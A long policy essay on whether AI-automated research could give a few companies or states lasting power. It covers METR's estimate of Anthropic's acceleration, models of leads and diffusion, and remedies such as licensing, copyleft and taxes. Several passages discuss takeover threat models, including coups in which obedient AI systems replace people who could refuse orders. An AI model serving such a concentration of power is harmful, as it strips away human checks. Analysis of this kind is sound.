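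In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) also invited companies and universities to help build open-weight models for science, which anyone could use. FedScoop reports that the first, Genesis-Science-1, is under development with Arcee, a US AI company. By itself, a free model would mostly help people who already have compute and laboratories. But the department owns 17 national laboratories, so it can also offer some of these scarce assets.

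Some large public research facilities, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, are generally free for scientists whose proposals are accepted and who intend to publish their results, while companies that want to keep their results private pay the full cost. Applying the same rule to AI systems and robotic laboratories would let researchers who cannot pay test their ideas, and would stop the public from subsidising results that companies keep private. A company could still patent a discovery before publishing it.

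## Whether gains from research turn into lasting power

Owners of models, chips or laboratories could earn a great deal from automated research and still lose their lead within a few years, as many rich companies have. The argument that they will gain lasting control has four premises:

1. Automated research produces very large gains.
2. A few parties can keep those gains.
3. They reinvest the gains in further research and advance faster than others can catch up.
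4. Their lead becomes control that nobody else can check.

The conclusion needs all four premises to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 24%, which is still high for something that would be hard to undo.

### How large the gains could be

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, conclude that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running costs fall about tenfold and the available hardware grows about 2.5-fold. While AI does little of the research, this growth adds little to total research effort.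 But once AI contributes as much as people do, one more year at the same pace would raise total effort about 13-fold.

However, more research effort may bring a much less than proportional increase in progress. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

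Physical experiments also limit the gains. Suppose a project takes 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days in a laboratory. Even if AI eliminated the first 80 days, the project would still take 20, making it only five times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this limit and expect the largest gains in fields where reasoning and simulation are enough, such as mathematics and computer science. AI research is close to being such a field, so rapid reinvestment is more plausible there than in medicine.

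### How much of the gain innovators keep

History suggests that innovators keep little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits to estimate that US innovators kept about 2% of that value between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they initially captured about 7% of the gain and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals caught up. Consumers received most of the rest through lower prices.

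If an innovation is useful forever and its owner's share of the yearly gain starts at a and declines at a rate d, the owner keeps a × r/(r + d) of the total value, where r is the interest rate. With Nordhaus's figures and 8% interest, the owner keeps 2%. The other rows show how much an owner would keep by starting with a larger share or losing it more slowly.

| Initial share of the gain | Yearly rate of loss | Share of total value kept |
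|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 40% | 20% | 11% |
| 40% | 5% | 25% |

Nordhaus's estimate is an average for an economy with thousands of competing innovators. The owner of the only good research model could start with a larger share, because its customers would have no good alternative. But it might not keep that share for long, because the best models lose much of their value within months, far faster than Nordhaus's 20% a year.

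Even 2% can be a lot of money if one company collects it from every field. If automated research added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, 2% would be $200 billion, about three times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Nordhaus also measured only money. A company might pass 98% of the value of its research on to consumers as cheaper medicines and better batteries, and still be the only one able to do the next round of research. His estimate is good evidence that a few innovators won't keep most of the wealth they create, but much weaker evidence about who will control research.

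### Closing the loop at Anthropic

Anthropic's central plan in its S-1 filing is to have its AI improve its AI, which is called "closing the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage in which AI agents could build and train models themselves. Agents currently run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, according to the same page.

The plan requires enormous reinvestment. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for compute at roughly $800 billion, which is about six times its cash on hand and equal to about 12 years of revenue at its recent pace. Spending this much could extend the company's lead, but it also makes the company depend on customers and investors, who can leave.

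METR's assessment is the best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but said it would not be surprised if the underlying speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

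The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

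Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that they also cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Readers can therefore examine some of the evidence that progress has sped up, but little of the evidence on why it did or whether it will continue. METR's agreement with Anthropic did at least allow it to disclose that the company had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

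A company's public account can also differ from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

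Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two to define dramatic acceleration due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

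### From faster research to a longer lead

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra's reasoning has three steps:

- AI improves through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double.
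- Finding better methods takes researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first increases, the rate of discovery rises with its square root. A threefold rate therefore needs nine times the labour.
- Each improvement is harder to find than the one before, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI first had to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine, and now has to multiply it by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12. Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

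Reports from staff are weak support for such a forecast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what Anthropic's growing code output implies about its researchers' productivity. He notes that if the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only so far. One reader replied that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones only about as often as before.

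METR's assessment compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. OpenAI reports heavy use of AI agents in its research too. If several companies double their pace of research at the same time, none gains on the others, and customers can still choose between them.

Faster progress would widen the leaders' advantage over everyone else, even if followers stayed the same number of months behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that effective training compute, which combines raw computing power with better algorithms, was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower nine months behind would have about a sixth as much as the leader. If the pace doubled, so that effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, a follower nine months behind would have about 1/32 as much.

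### A simple model of leads and diffusion

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let R be the leader's capability divided by the follower's, so that R = 1 means they are equal. The natural logarithm of R changes each year at the rate

g − (s − b) ln R

Here g is the leader's basic growth advantage, which might come from having more compute. The feedback from reinvestment, b, arises because a larger lead brings in more money and better AI researchers, which extend the lead. The rate of diffusion, s, reflects how a larger lead also gives the follower more to learn from publications, new staff or distillation.

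If s is larger than b, the lead stops growing when ln R reaches g/(s − b). If s is equal to or smaller than b, the lead grows without limit in the model. The table uses g = 0.2 and b = 0.3 and assumes the two parties start equal.

| Diffusion rate s | R after 5 years | R after 10 years | R after 20 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | About 2.7 |
| 0.35 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 12.5 | About 55 |
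| 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 31 | About 350,000 | None |

Reducing s from 0.5 to 0.35 raises the limit twentyfold. A modest change in the rules could therefore have a very large effect if diffusion is only slightly stronger than reinvestment, and very little otherwise. The four cases also look similar at first, so a government that measured a threefold lead after five years could not easily tell whether the lead would level off or keep growing.

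The model is no longer realistic when it produces a figure of 350,000. As ideas get harder to find, b should fall. A large lead would also attract more imitators and spies, which should raise s.

Intellectual property rules act mainly on s:

| Rule | Effect on diffusion |
|---|---|
| Publishing patent applications after 18 months | Raises it, because rivals can read how an invention works |
| A patent's exclusive right | Lowers it for up to 20 years, for whatever the patent covers |
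| Trade secret protection | Lowers it for as long as the secret holds |
| Contract terms against building competing models | Lower it, if companies can enforce them |
| California's refusal to enforce most non-compete agreements | Raises it, because staff take what they know to rivals |
| Licences that let anyone copy and modify a model | Raise it |

The rules somewhat affect the other two numbers. Patent royalties and customers' data give the leader more to reinvest, which raises b, and expensive licences for training data can raise g by slowing newcomers down. But a company with more chips and a better research model would have an advantage even without patents or copyrights.

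### Slower diffusion in the US economy

Diffusion may already have slowed in ordinary industries. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates studied the American economy since about 1980 in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023). Over that period, sales became concentrated in fewer firms, profit margins rose, fewer new firms appeared and workers received a smaller share of income.

Akcigit and Ates built a mathematical model in which a leader and a follower compete in each industry. They used it to compare several possible causes of these trends, including lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher barriers to new firms and slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers. Slower diffusion explained the trends best. They also found that firms with the largest patent portfolios had increased their share of new patents, which fits the idea that leaders use patents to keep followers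 away.

However, they did not observe diffusion directly. They inferred that it had slowed from a pattern of supposed effects, and other causes could produce a similar pattern. Software, for example, costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, which favours large firms even when their rivals know how it works.

In the model, a firm far ahead of its only rival also has less reason to innovate, because it is not about to lose its customers. This works against runaway leads. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would reinvest less as their lead grew. But a company that wants superintelligence for its own sake, or that fears a foreign government will build it first, may not slow down.

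### Whether a lead becomes control

A large technical lead does not always bring control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use its monopoly to dictate Soviet policy, and in those years it had few bombs and little wish for another war. Soviet spies helped to shorten the lead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could give its owners a more lasting advantage, partly because institutions would have too little time to respond. They imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the talks, wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide. Legislatures and courts take even longer to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover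 by whoever controls superintelligence as one of the main dangers.

Automation could also remove a check within organisations. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed help from others, who may refuse. A leader whose AI systems obey only him would need less help. In an AI company, researchers can object to a plan, resign or warn outsiders. If a few people supervise thousands of agents, fewer people know enough to warn anyone, and the company can read every message the agents send.

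Anthropic's formal checks on its founders may be weaker than they look. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders can overrule the trust that chooses most of the company's board, if the employees support them. Anthropic plans to issue employees a class of shares with voting rights only on certain matters. This lets employees check the founders' power, provided there are enough employees and they know what the company is doing.

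A company might also keep its fastest progress secret, for example to avoid regulation or to make itself less of a target for rivals and foreign spies. It could sell older models to cover its costs while using the newest ones for research. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic was using internally.

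Complete secrecy would be hard to maintain. Large data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city, and companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars have to explain themselves to investors. Anthropic's plan to sell shares legally required it to disclose important facts, and it disclosed in a filing for the sale that it had met its own threshold. Partial secrecy is more likely and already exists, since the public knows roughly how fast Anthropic is advancing but not why.

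Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that fast progress inside AI companies will quickly remake society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers mainly tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate how fast AI is improving at strategy or persuasion.

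Their disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse depends largely on how much cooperation a leader needs. A company that designs a new drug needs volunteers, regulators and doctors before it can earn anything, so those people can slow it down or refuse. A company needs far less cooperation to train its next model or break into a rival's computers. On present evidence, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem right about medicine and most of the economy. Their argument is less reassuring about AI research, where Anthropic can adopt a new tool the day it is ready.

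Both groups want stronger institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments and companies to start now, because agreements to share power may become impossible once one party no longer needs them.

Other people worry more about too many parties having powerful AI than about too few. Faster diffusion limits a leader's advantage, but it also gives more people the means to attack computer networks or design a dangerous virus. People with this concern may prefer a few closely supervised developers, though that only helps if the supervisors can see what the developers are doing and stop them.

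### What a state can do to a dominant company

Even when a company controls its weights, the state controls the police, the courts and the laws that protect the company's property. The US Commerce Department can act quickly, as it did in June 2026, when its export restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Competition law is much slower. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up in January 1984. In the simple model, a leader with s = 0.3 would increase its lead about sixfold in those nine years. The government sued Google over its search business in 2020. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but in 2025 he declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser.

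Governments can also take over companies, and an essay on *Schneier on Security* has proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. A US president may need permission from Congress first. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* that he had no power to seize them without authority from Congress.

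A legislature could begin by demanding information. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Trade secrets are not absolutely protected from subpoenas under US law, and a committee could read METR's unredacted evidence in private. That would strengthen the checks on Anthropic without helping its rivals. A company's need for confidentiality is therefore a poor reason to withhold its methods from an overseer who can keep a secret, though it is a good reason not to publish them.

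The state loses much of this power if it comes to depend on the company. Suppose the company's model runs a government's cyber defences and writes most of its software. Officials who wanted to discipline the company would risk losing those services, and they might need the company's own AI to understand what they were regulating.

The East India Company, a British trading business, is an extreme example of a company that became hard for its supervisors to control. In the early 19th century, it ruled much of India and had an army of roughly 260,000 men. The British Parliament began to tighten control over the company in 1773, ended the last of its trading monopoly in 1833 and transferred its government of India to the Crown in 1858, after a major rebellion. Parliament took 85 years to end the company's rule, and most Indians still had no say in who governed them.

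### If the state is the dominant party

A government that took over the leading AI company would also take over its lead. Whether power was then concentrated would depend on who could stop the officials in charge of the models. A court could block the officials' orders, but that would be a check only if the officials obeyed the court.

Governments have also depended on people to carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems could replace the people who carry out orders. They suggest designing military and government AI systems to follow the law rather than one person, and having several independent groups check the systems for hidden loyalties.

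Intellectual property law can stop rivals from using a company's inventions, but it offers little protection against a state. The US government can issue secrecy orders, and it can use a patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays compensation.

Other countries may be a stronger check, if they are not too far behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. The leading state has reasons to do the opposite, because export controls and measures against distillation slow its adversaries, but these can also slow its allies and its own universities.

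## Rules that force or encourage sharing, and how they have worked

Export controls slow the spread of knowledge, but other rules speed it up by requiring owners to share or paying them to. Economists have measured the effects of several such rules, mostly those on patents, because patents leave a public record. They know much less about forced sharing of secrets, which matter more than patents for control of AI research.

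### German chemistry after the First World War

A compulsory licence lets others use protected knowledge without its owner's consent. Under the TRIPS agreement, an applicant normally has to seek a voluntary licence first, except in an emergency, and the owner still receives payment. In 2007 Brazil issued a compulsory licence for Merck's HIV drug efavirenz and imported Indian copies for about $0.45 a pill, instead of paying Merck $1.59. Merck called this an "expropriation of intellectual property" that would hurt patients who need new drugs (quoted in Moser and Voena 2012, *Compulsory Licensing*).

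Moser and Voena studied a much larger case. During the First World War, the US government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners. Between 1919 and 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to American firms at below-market rates.

Moser and Voena divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained a licensed patent. They estimate that the licences led American inventors to patent about 20% more in those fields. French inventors, who could not get licences, did not patent more in the same fields, which suggests that the wartime absence of German competitors does not explain the increase. At the chemical company DuPont, a licence held by DuPont itself had about four times the effect of one held by another firm. This suggests that firms learned mainly by making the products.

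The licences did not drive German inventors away. In the chemical classes studied, the number of US patents they received rose from 32 in 1919 to 353 in 1930. Jörg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser later found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in German firms' own inventions, perhaps because those firms faced more competition.

However, the owners did their research without expecting to lose control of their patents. A company that expects a compulsory licence on every valuable discovery might do less research or keep more of it secret. A wartime confiscation cannot show how large that effect would be.

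### The Bell patents

In January 1956, the US government settled an antitrust lawsuit against the Bell System, which ran most American telephone lines and made over 90% of the equipment. The settlement did not break up Bell, but it required the company to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge and later ones at reasonable royalties. It also barred Bell from industries outside telecommunications. More than half of the free patents were mainly useful in those industries.

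*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matched Bell's patents with about 70,000 others of the same age and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. New patents have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even those that are free to use, so citations give a rough measure of follow-on innovation. Until 1954, other companies cited both groups at the same rate. From 1955, when companies could already see the settlement coming, to 1960, they cited Bell's patents about 17% more than would be expected from the comparison group. Citations rose by 32% among individual inventors and young, small companies, but by only about 6% among the rest. They did not rise among General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licences from Bell.

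Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's patents for free and still have nobody to sell to. Compulsory licences on AI patents could fail in the same way if the owner also controls the chips or the access to customers that a rival needs.

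Bell did not cut back its research much in response, though it shifted the work towards telephones. Its laboratories employed 10,000 people in 1955 and 12,000 in 1960. But Bell was a regulated monopoly that could count on a steady return, whereas an AI company has to persuade investors to pay for its next model. Watzinger and colleagues also note that licensing normally shortens the time a leader can profit from an invention. Bell had no sales to lose in the industries where innovation rose, so the case shows the benefit of licensing but not this drawback.

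### When the valuable knowledge stays secret

A patent licence gives a firm permission to use an invention, but the firm may still not know how to make it work. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, specified temperatures and pressures but disclosed little about the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's patents and machines but could not work out how to make 63 of Bayer's drugs, because the American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors. DuPont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. These problems help to explain why the licences had their strongest effect on American patenting only after 1931.

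Bell taught other companies about the transistor as well as licensing its patents. In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course that included a factory visit. Thirty companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance. After the 1956 settlement, foreign companies could use Bell's patents for free but received no technical help, and Watzinger and colleagues found that the settlement had a smaller effect on them than on American companies. Foreign companies may also have had less interest in the American market, so the lack of technical help may not explain the whole difference.

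In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-related patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach others how to make its vaccine. The South African company Afrigen used public information to produce a small laboratory batch by early 2022. By then the worst of the pandemic had passed, and turning the batch into an approved product would still have taken much more work.

Compulsory patent licences would do little to spread the ability to build advanced AI, because AI companies keep their most useful training methods secret. A law would have to compel them to disclose those methods or hand over model weights.

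Governments have forced companies to disclose secrets before, but slowly. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to connect their servers to Windows. Microsoft lost its appeal in 2007, and in 2008 the Commission fined it €899 million for charging too much for the information, which a court later cut to €860 million. In the Google search case, a judge ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors. An order to hand over a particular AI model would be of little use after a delay like the one in the Microsoft case, because the model would be obsolete.

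A standing duty to share would work faster. For example, a law could require companies to release the weights of every research model a fixed time after first using it. The owner of the model that cost $1.5 billion to develop and earned $2 billion a year while it had no equal would break even with a delay of nine months. A shorter delay would discourage investment unless the owner had another source of income. The law would also have to cover models used only inside the company, or owners could avoid it by not selling their best ones. Releasing the weights would also spread any dangerous abilities the models had.

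### Leaving discoveries in the public domain

The sequencing of the human genome offers a good comparison between open and closed knowledge. The company Celera sequenced genes in competition with a public project that published its data for everyone. Celera sold its data to companies and let academics see it for free if they agreed not to pass it on. These restrictions lasted two years at most, because the public project had sequenced the same genes by 2003.

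In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with genes that were already public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of genetic tests by about 20–30%. The Celera genes had still not caught up by 2009, years after the data had become free, so even a short period of exclusivity can have a lasting effect. The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because competition from the company may have made the public project finish sooner.

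With Bhaven Sampat, Williams then found that gene patents had, on average, almost no effect on later research and product development. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) compares genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. It also uses the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so luck partly decides which genes are patented.

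Part of the explanation may be that patent owners have to publish what their patents cover and rarely sue academic researchers. Celera's contracts restricted the data itself. AI companies' terms for their models resemble Celera's contracts more than gene patents, because they control who can use the models and what customers may do with the results.

Patents can still obstruct later work in some industries. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied Federal Circuit rulings on whether patents were valid. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges strike down more patents than others, so they could separate the effect of a ruling from the quality of the patent. When the court invalidated a patent, later citations to it rose by about 50% on average. The increase came in computers, electronics and medical technology, mainly from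 small companies building on the former patents of large ones. They found no such increase in drugs and chemicals.

The figure probably overstates the effect of an ordinary patent, because companies only go to court over patents that matter to them. Even so, it is consistent with the Bell study's finding that small companies benefit most.

Opening access to a research tool may help more than opening access to a product. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made it easier for academics to use the company's patented laboratory mice. Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), found that research using these mice then grew, attracted new researchers and became more varied.

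Placing a discovery in the public domain does not fund its validation, and the tool that made it may stay private, as it did with OpenAI's mathematical results.

### Copyleft

Anyone may take work from the public domain, improve it and keep the improved version private. Copyleft licences try to prevent this by letting anyone use and change a work, provided that any changed version they distribute carries the same licence. The best known is the GPL, which covers the kernel of the Linux operating system.

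The GPL uses the author's copyright to keep the work open. Someone who breaks its conditions has no permission to copy the work and may be infringing copyright. The Federal Circuit enforced the conditions of a similar open-source licence in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). In 2003, programmers discovered Linux in a Linksys router, and the GPL obliged the company to publish the router's code. Volunteers used that code to start OpenWrt, a free operating system that now runs on many companies' routers.

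Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin used to prefer permissive licences, which let people close their own versions. *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (The Block, 2025) reports that he switched to favouring copyleft in July 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*, he thinks open-source software has entered a more competitive and concentrated era. Under a permissive licence, a large company can combine everyone's published work with its own private improvements. Copyleft gives companies access to the shared work only if they give something back.

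Automated research weakens copyleft in several ways:

- The GPL's duty to share begins when someone distributes the software. A company can change a GPL program, run it on its own servers and share nothing. A stricter licence, the AGPL, also covers use over a network, but not work that stays entirely inside a company.
- Copyleft depends on copyright, which AI-written code and model weights may lack. The developer would then have only a contract with the first recipient.
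- If an AI system can write a new program with the same functions in a day, which copyright does not prevent, a company has less reason to accept the conditions on the old one.

Copyleft can also give power to the original owner. A company that owns all the copyright in a program can offer it to the public under the GPL and sell exemptions to businesses that do not want to share, while everyone else has to follow the GPL. This is called dual licensing. LWN, a news site about free software, reports a talk in which the speaker, Fontana, described it as an unintended "control point".

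### Taxing proprietary technology

Buterin went further in an essay on the balance of power (Buterin 2026, *Vitalik*, a translation). He argues that economies of scale make large organisations grow faster than small ones. If one party has twice another's resources, it may make more than twice the progress and be 2.02 times as large a year later. The spread of ideas and the difficulty of coordinating large organisations used to limit such leads. Buterin thinks products that customers can use but not inspect or change are weakening the first limit, and automation is weakening the second. He wants governments to force ideas to spread more widely.

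His examples include the EU's common charging socket, China's rules on technology transfer and bans on contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. These spread quite different things. A common socket lets any charger fit a phone but doesn't teach anyone how to make one. China's rules come closer to sharing capability. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (2020), by Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues, found that Chinese carmakers did learn from foreign companies that had to form joint ventures with them. But much of the knowledge travelled with workers and through shared suppliers, and these routes did not depend on the joint ventures.

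Buterin also proposes taxing both domestic and foreign products according to how proprietary they are. The rate would fall to zero for a company that shared its technology. The government would need a measure of openness that companies could not easily manipulate. Otherwise, a company might publish an old model to qualify for the low rate while keeping its newest one private.

The tax would lead to sharing only if it cost more than secrecy was worth. At its recent pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so a 2% tax would come to about $1.3 billion. If such a company had a secret method that gave it an advantage worth $2 billion a year, it would pay the tax and keep the secret, so the tax would raise money without spreading control. At 4%, the tax would be about $2.7 billion, and sharing would be cheaper.

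Buterin also suggests a Harberger tax on intellectual property, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. In the usual version, an owner declares what a right is worth, pays tax on that value each year and must sell to anyone who offers that price. This discourages owners from declaring too little, which risks losing the right, or too much, which raises their tax.

This could discourage companies from filing patents in bulk. Suppose a company has 1,000 patents, one worth $10 million and the rest worthless except as threats. With a 5% tax, honest declarations would cost it $500,000 a year, and anyone could take the other 999 patents for nothing. Declaring $100,000 for each of those to keep them would cost about $5 million more a year.

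The tax works less well for a dominant model. If a company valued its weights at $100 billion, it would owe $5 billion a year. The richest AI companies could afford that, and few buyers could pay $100 billion. A rival might also earn less from the model than its owner did, since the two companies would compete and cut their prices. The seller would also have to give up all its copies, or the sale would not transfer exclusive control.

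### Buyouts and prizes

Governments can also buy valuable patents and place them in the public domain, as the economist Michael Kremer proposed in *Patent Buyouts* (1998). Setting the price is the hard part, because the owner knows more about the invention than officials do.

Kremer's solution is an auction in which companies bid for the patent. The government usually buys it at a price based on their bids, plus a markup because inventions tend to be worth more to society than to their owners. In a small share of cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent instead, so bidders have a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth.

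The cutting-tool coating could earn its owner $40 million, but sixty of the hundred factories went without it. If the government bought out the owner for $40 million and made the coating free, all hundred factories could use it and the $18 million of lost benefit would be recovered. But an auction bases the buyout price on the invention's value, not its development cost, so the government would still pay $40 million or more even if AI had found the coating for $1 million.

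The owner might also bribe a bidder to bid too high. If the highest bidder has a 10% chance of having to buy, a bid of $80 million for a patent worth $40 million would cost the bidder $4 million on average and could bring the owner an extra $40 million. Basing the price on lower bids makes this harder, unless most of the bidders collude.

In 1839, France bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, in exchange for pensions for Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner. It published the method, which spread quickly through Europe. The purchase included the instructions, so users received the know-how that a compulsory patent licence often leaves out. Daguerre had patented the method in England, where photographers still had to pay to use it.

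A prize sets the reward in advance and can also pay for validation. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers received a guaranteed extra payment for each dose but had to keep supplying the vaccine at a low price afterwards. They kept their patents, so the arrangement widened access to the vaccine but not to the technology behind it.

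Prizes need a clear goal, and nobody can set one for a discovery that nobody has imagined. Prizes could also concentrate power further if the owner of the best private model won most of them. Anyone could use the results for free, but the winner could spend the prize money on an even better model.

### Sending royalties to a public fund

A government could leave owners in control and take a share of their income. In the Shapley example, where a few owners divided a discovery's value, a levy could move money to the public without giving the public access to any model.

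The licensing of the Cohen–Boyer patents shows that an invention can earn royalties and still be widely available. The patents covered a basic method for combining DNA, which Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California developed in the 1970s. Stanford licensed the method to any company that would pay, starting at $10,000 a year, so no company could keep it to itself. The two universities earned about $255 million from 468 licensees. The patents expired in 1997, whereas a public fund's claim on a company could last longer.

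*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies voluntarily promise in advance to give away a rising share of profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. Agreeing costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. But a company that later made them could be rich enough to resist anyone who tried to enforce the promise.

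A levy on profits can slow a leader down by leaving it less to reinvest, but it does not raise the diffusion rate. Spending the revenue on public compute, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, could let more people do research. Cash payments to citizens would spread income without changing who has control.

### The argument that sharing spreads the means of harm

The main objection to openness is that knowledge can be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described changing a drug-design model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more poisonous. They had built the model partly from open-source software and public data. They did not make any of the molecules, and anyone trying to make them would still need chemicals, equipment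 and skill. But a model that can also plan the synthesis would remove part of that obstacle.

The risk rises with the number of people who have an unrestricted model. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, deliberately or by carelessness. The chance of at least one disaster a year is then about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with 1,000. Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, so a government that releases a dangerous model cannot correct the mistake.

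*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but rejects secrecy as the answer. It points out that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge them. It also objects to a few companies deciding who may work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do.

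In the numerical example, five holders are safer only if none of them would use the model to seize power and the others could stop one who tried. A disaster caused by one holder among 1,000 might also be easier to contain, because the other 999 could use the same abilities for defence. Defence by the other holders helps in computer security if they can repair their systems as fast as attackers find flaws. It helps less with a new biological virus, which can spread before anyone has tested and produced a vaccine.

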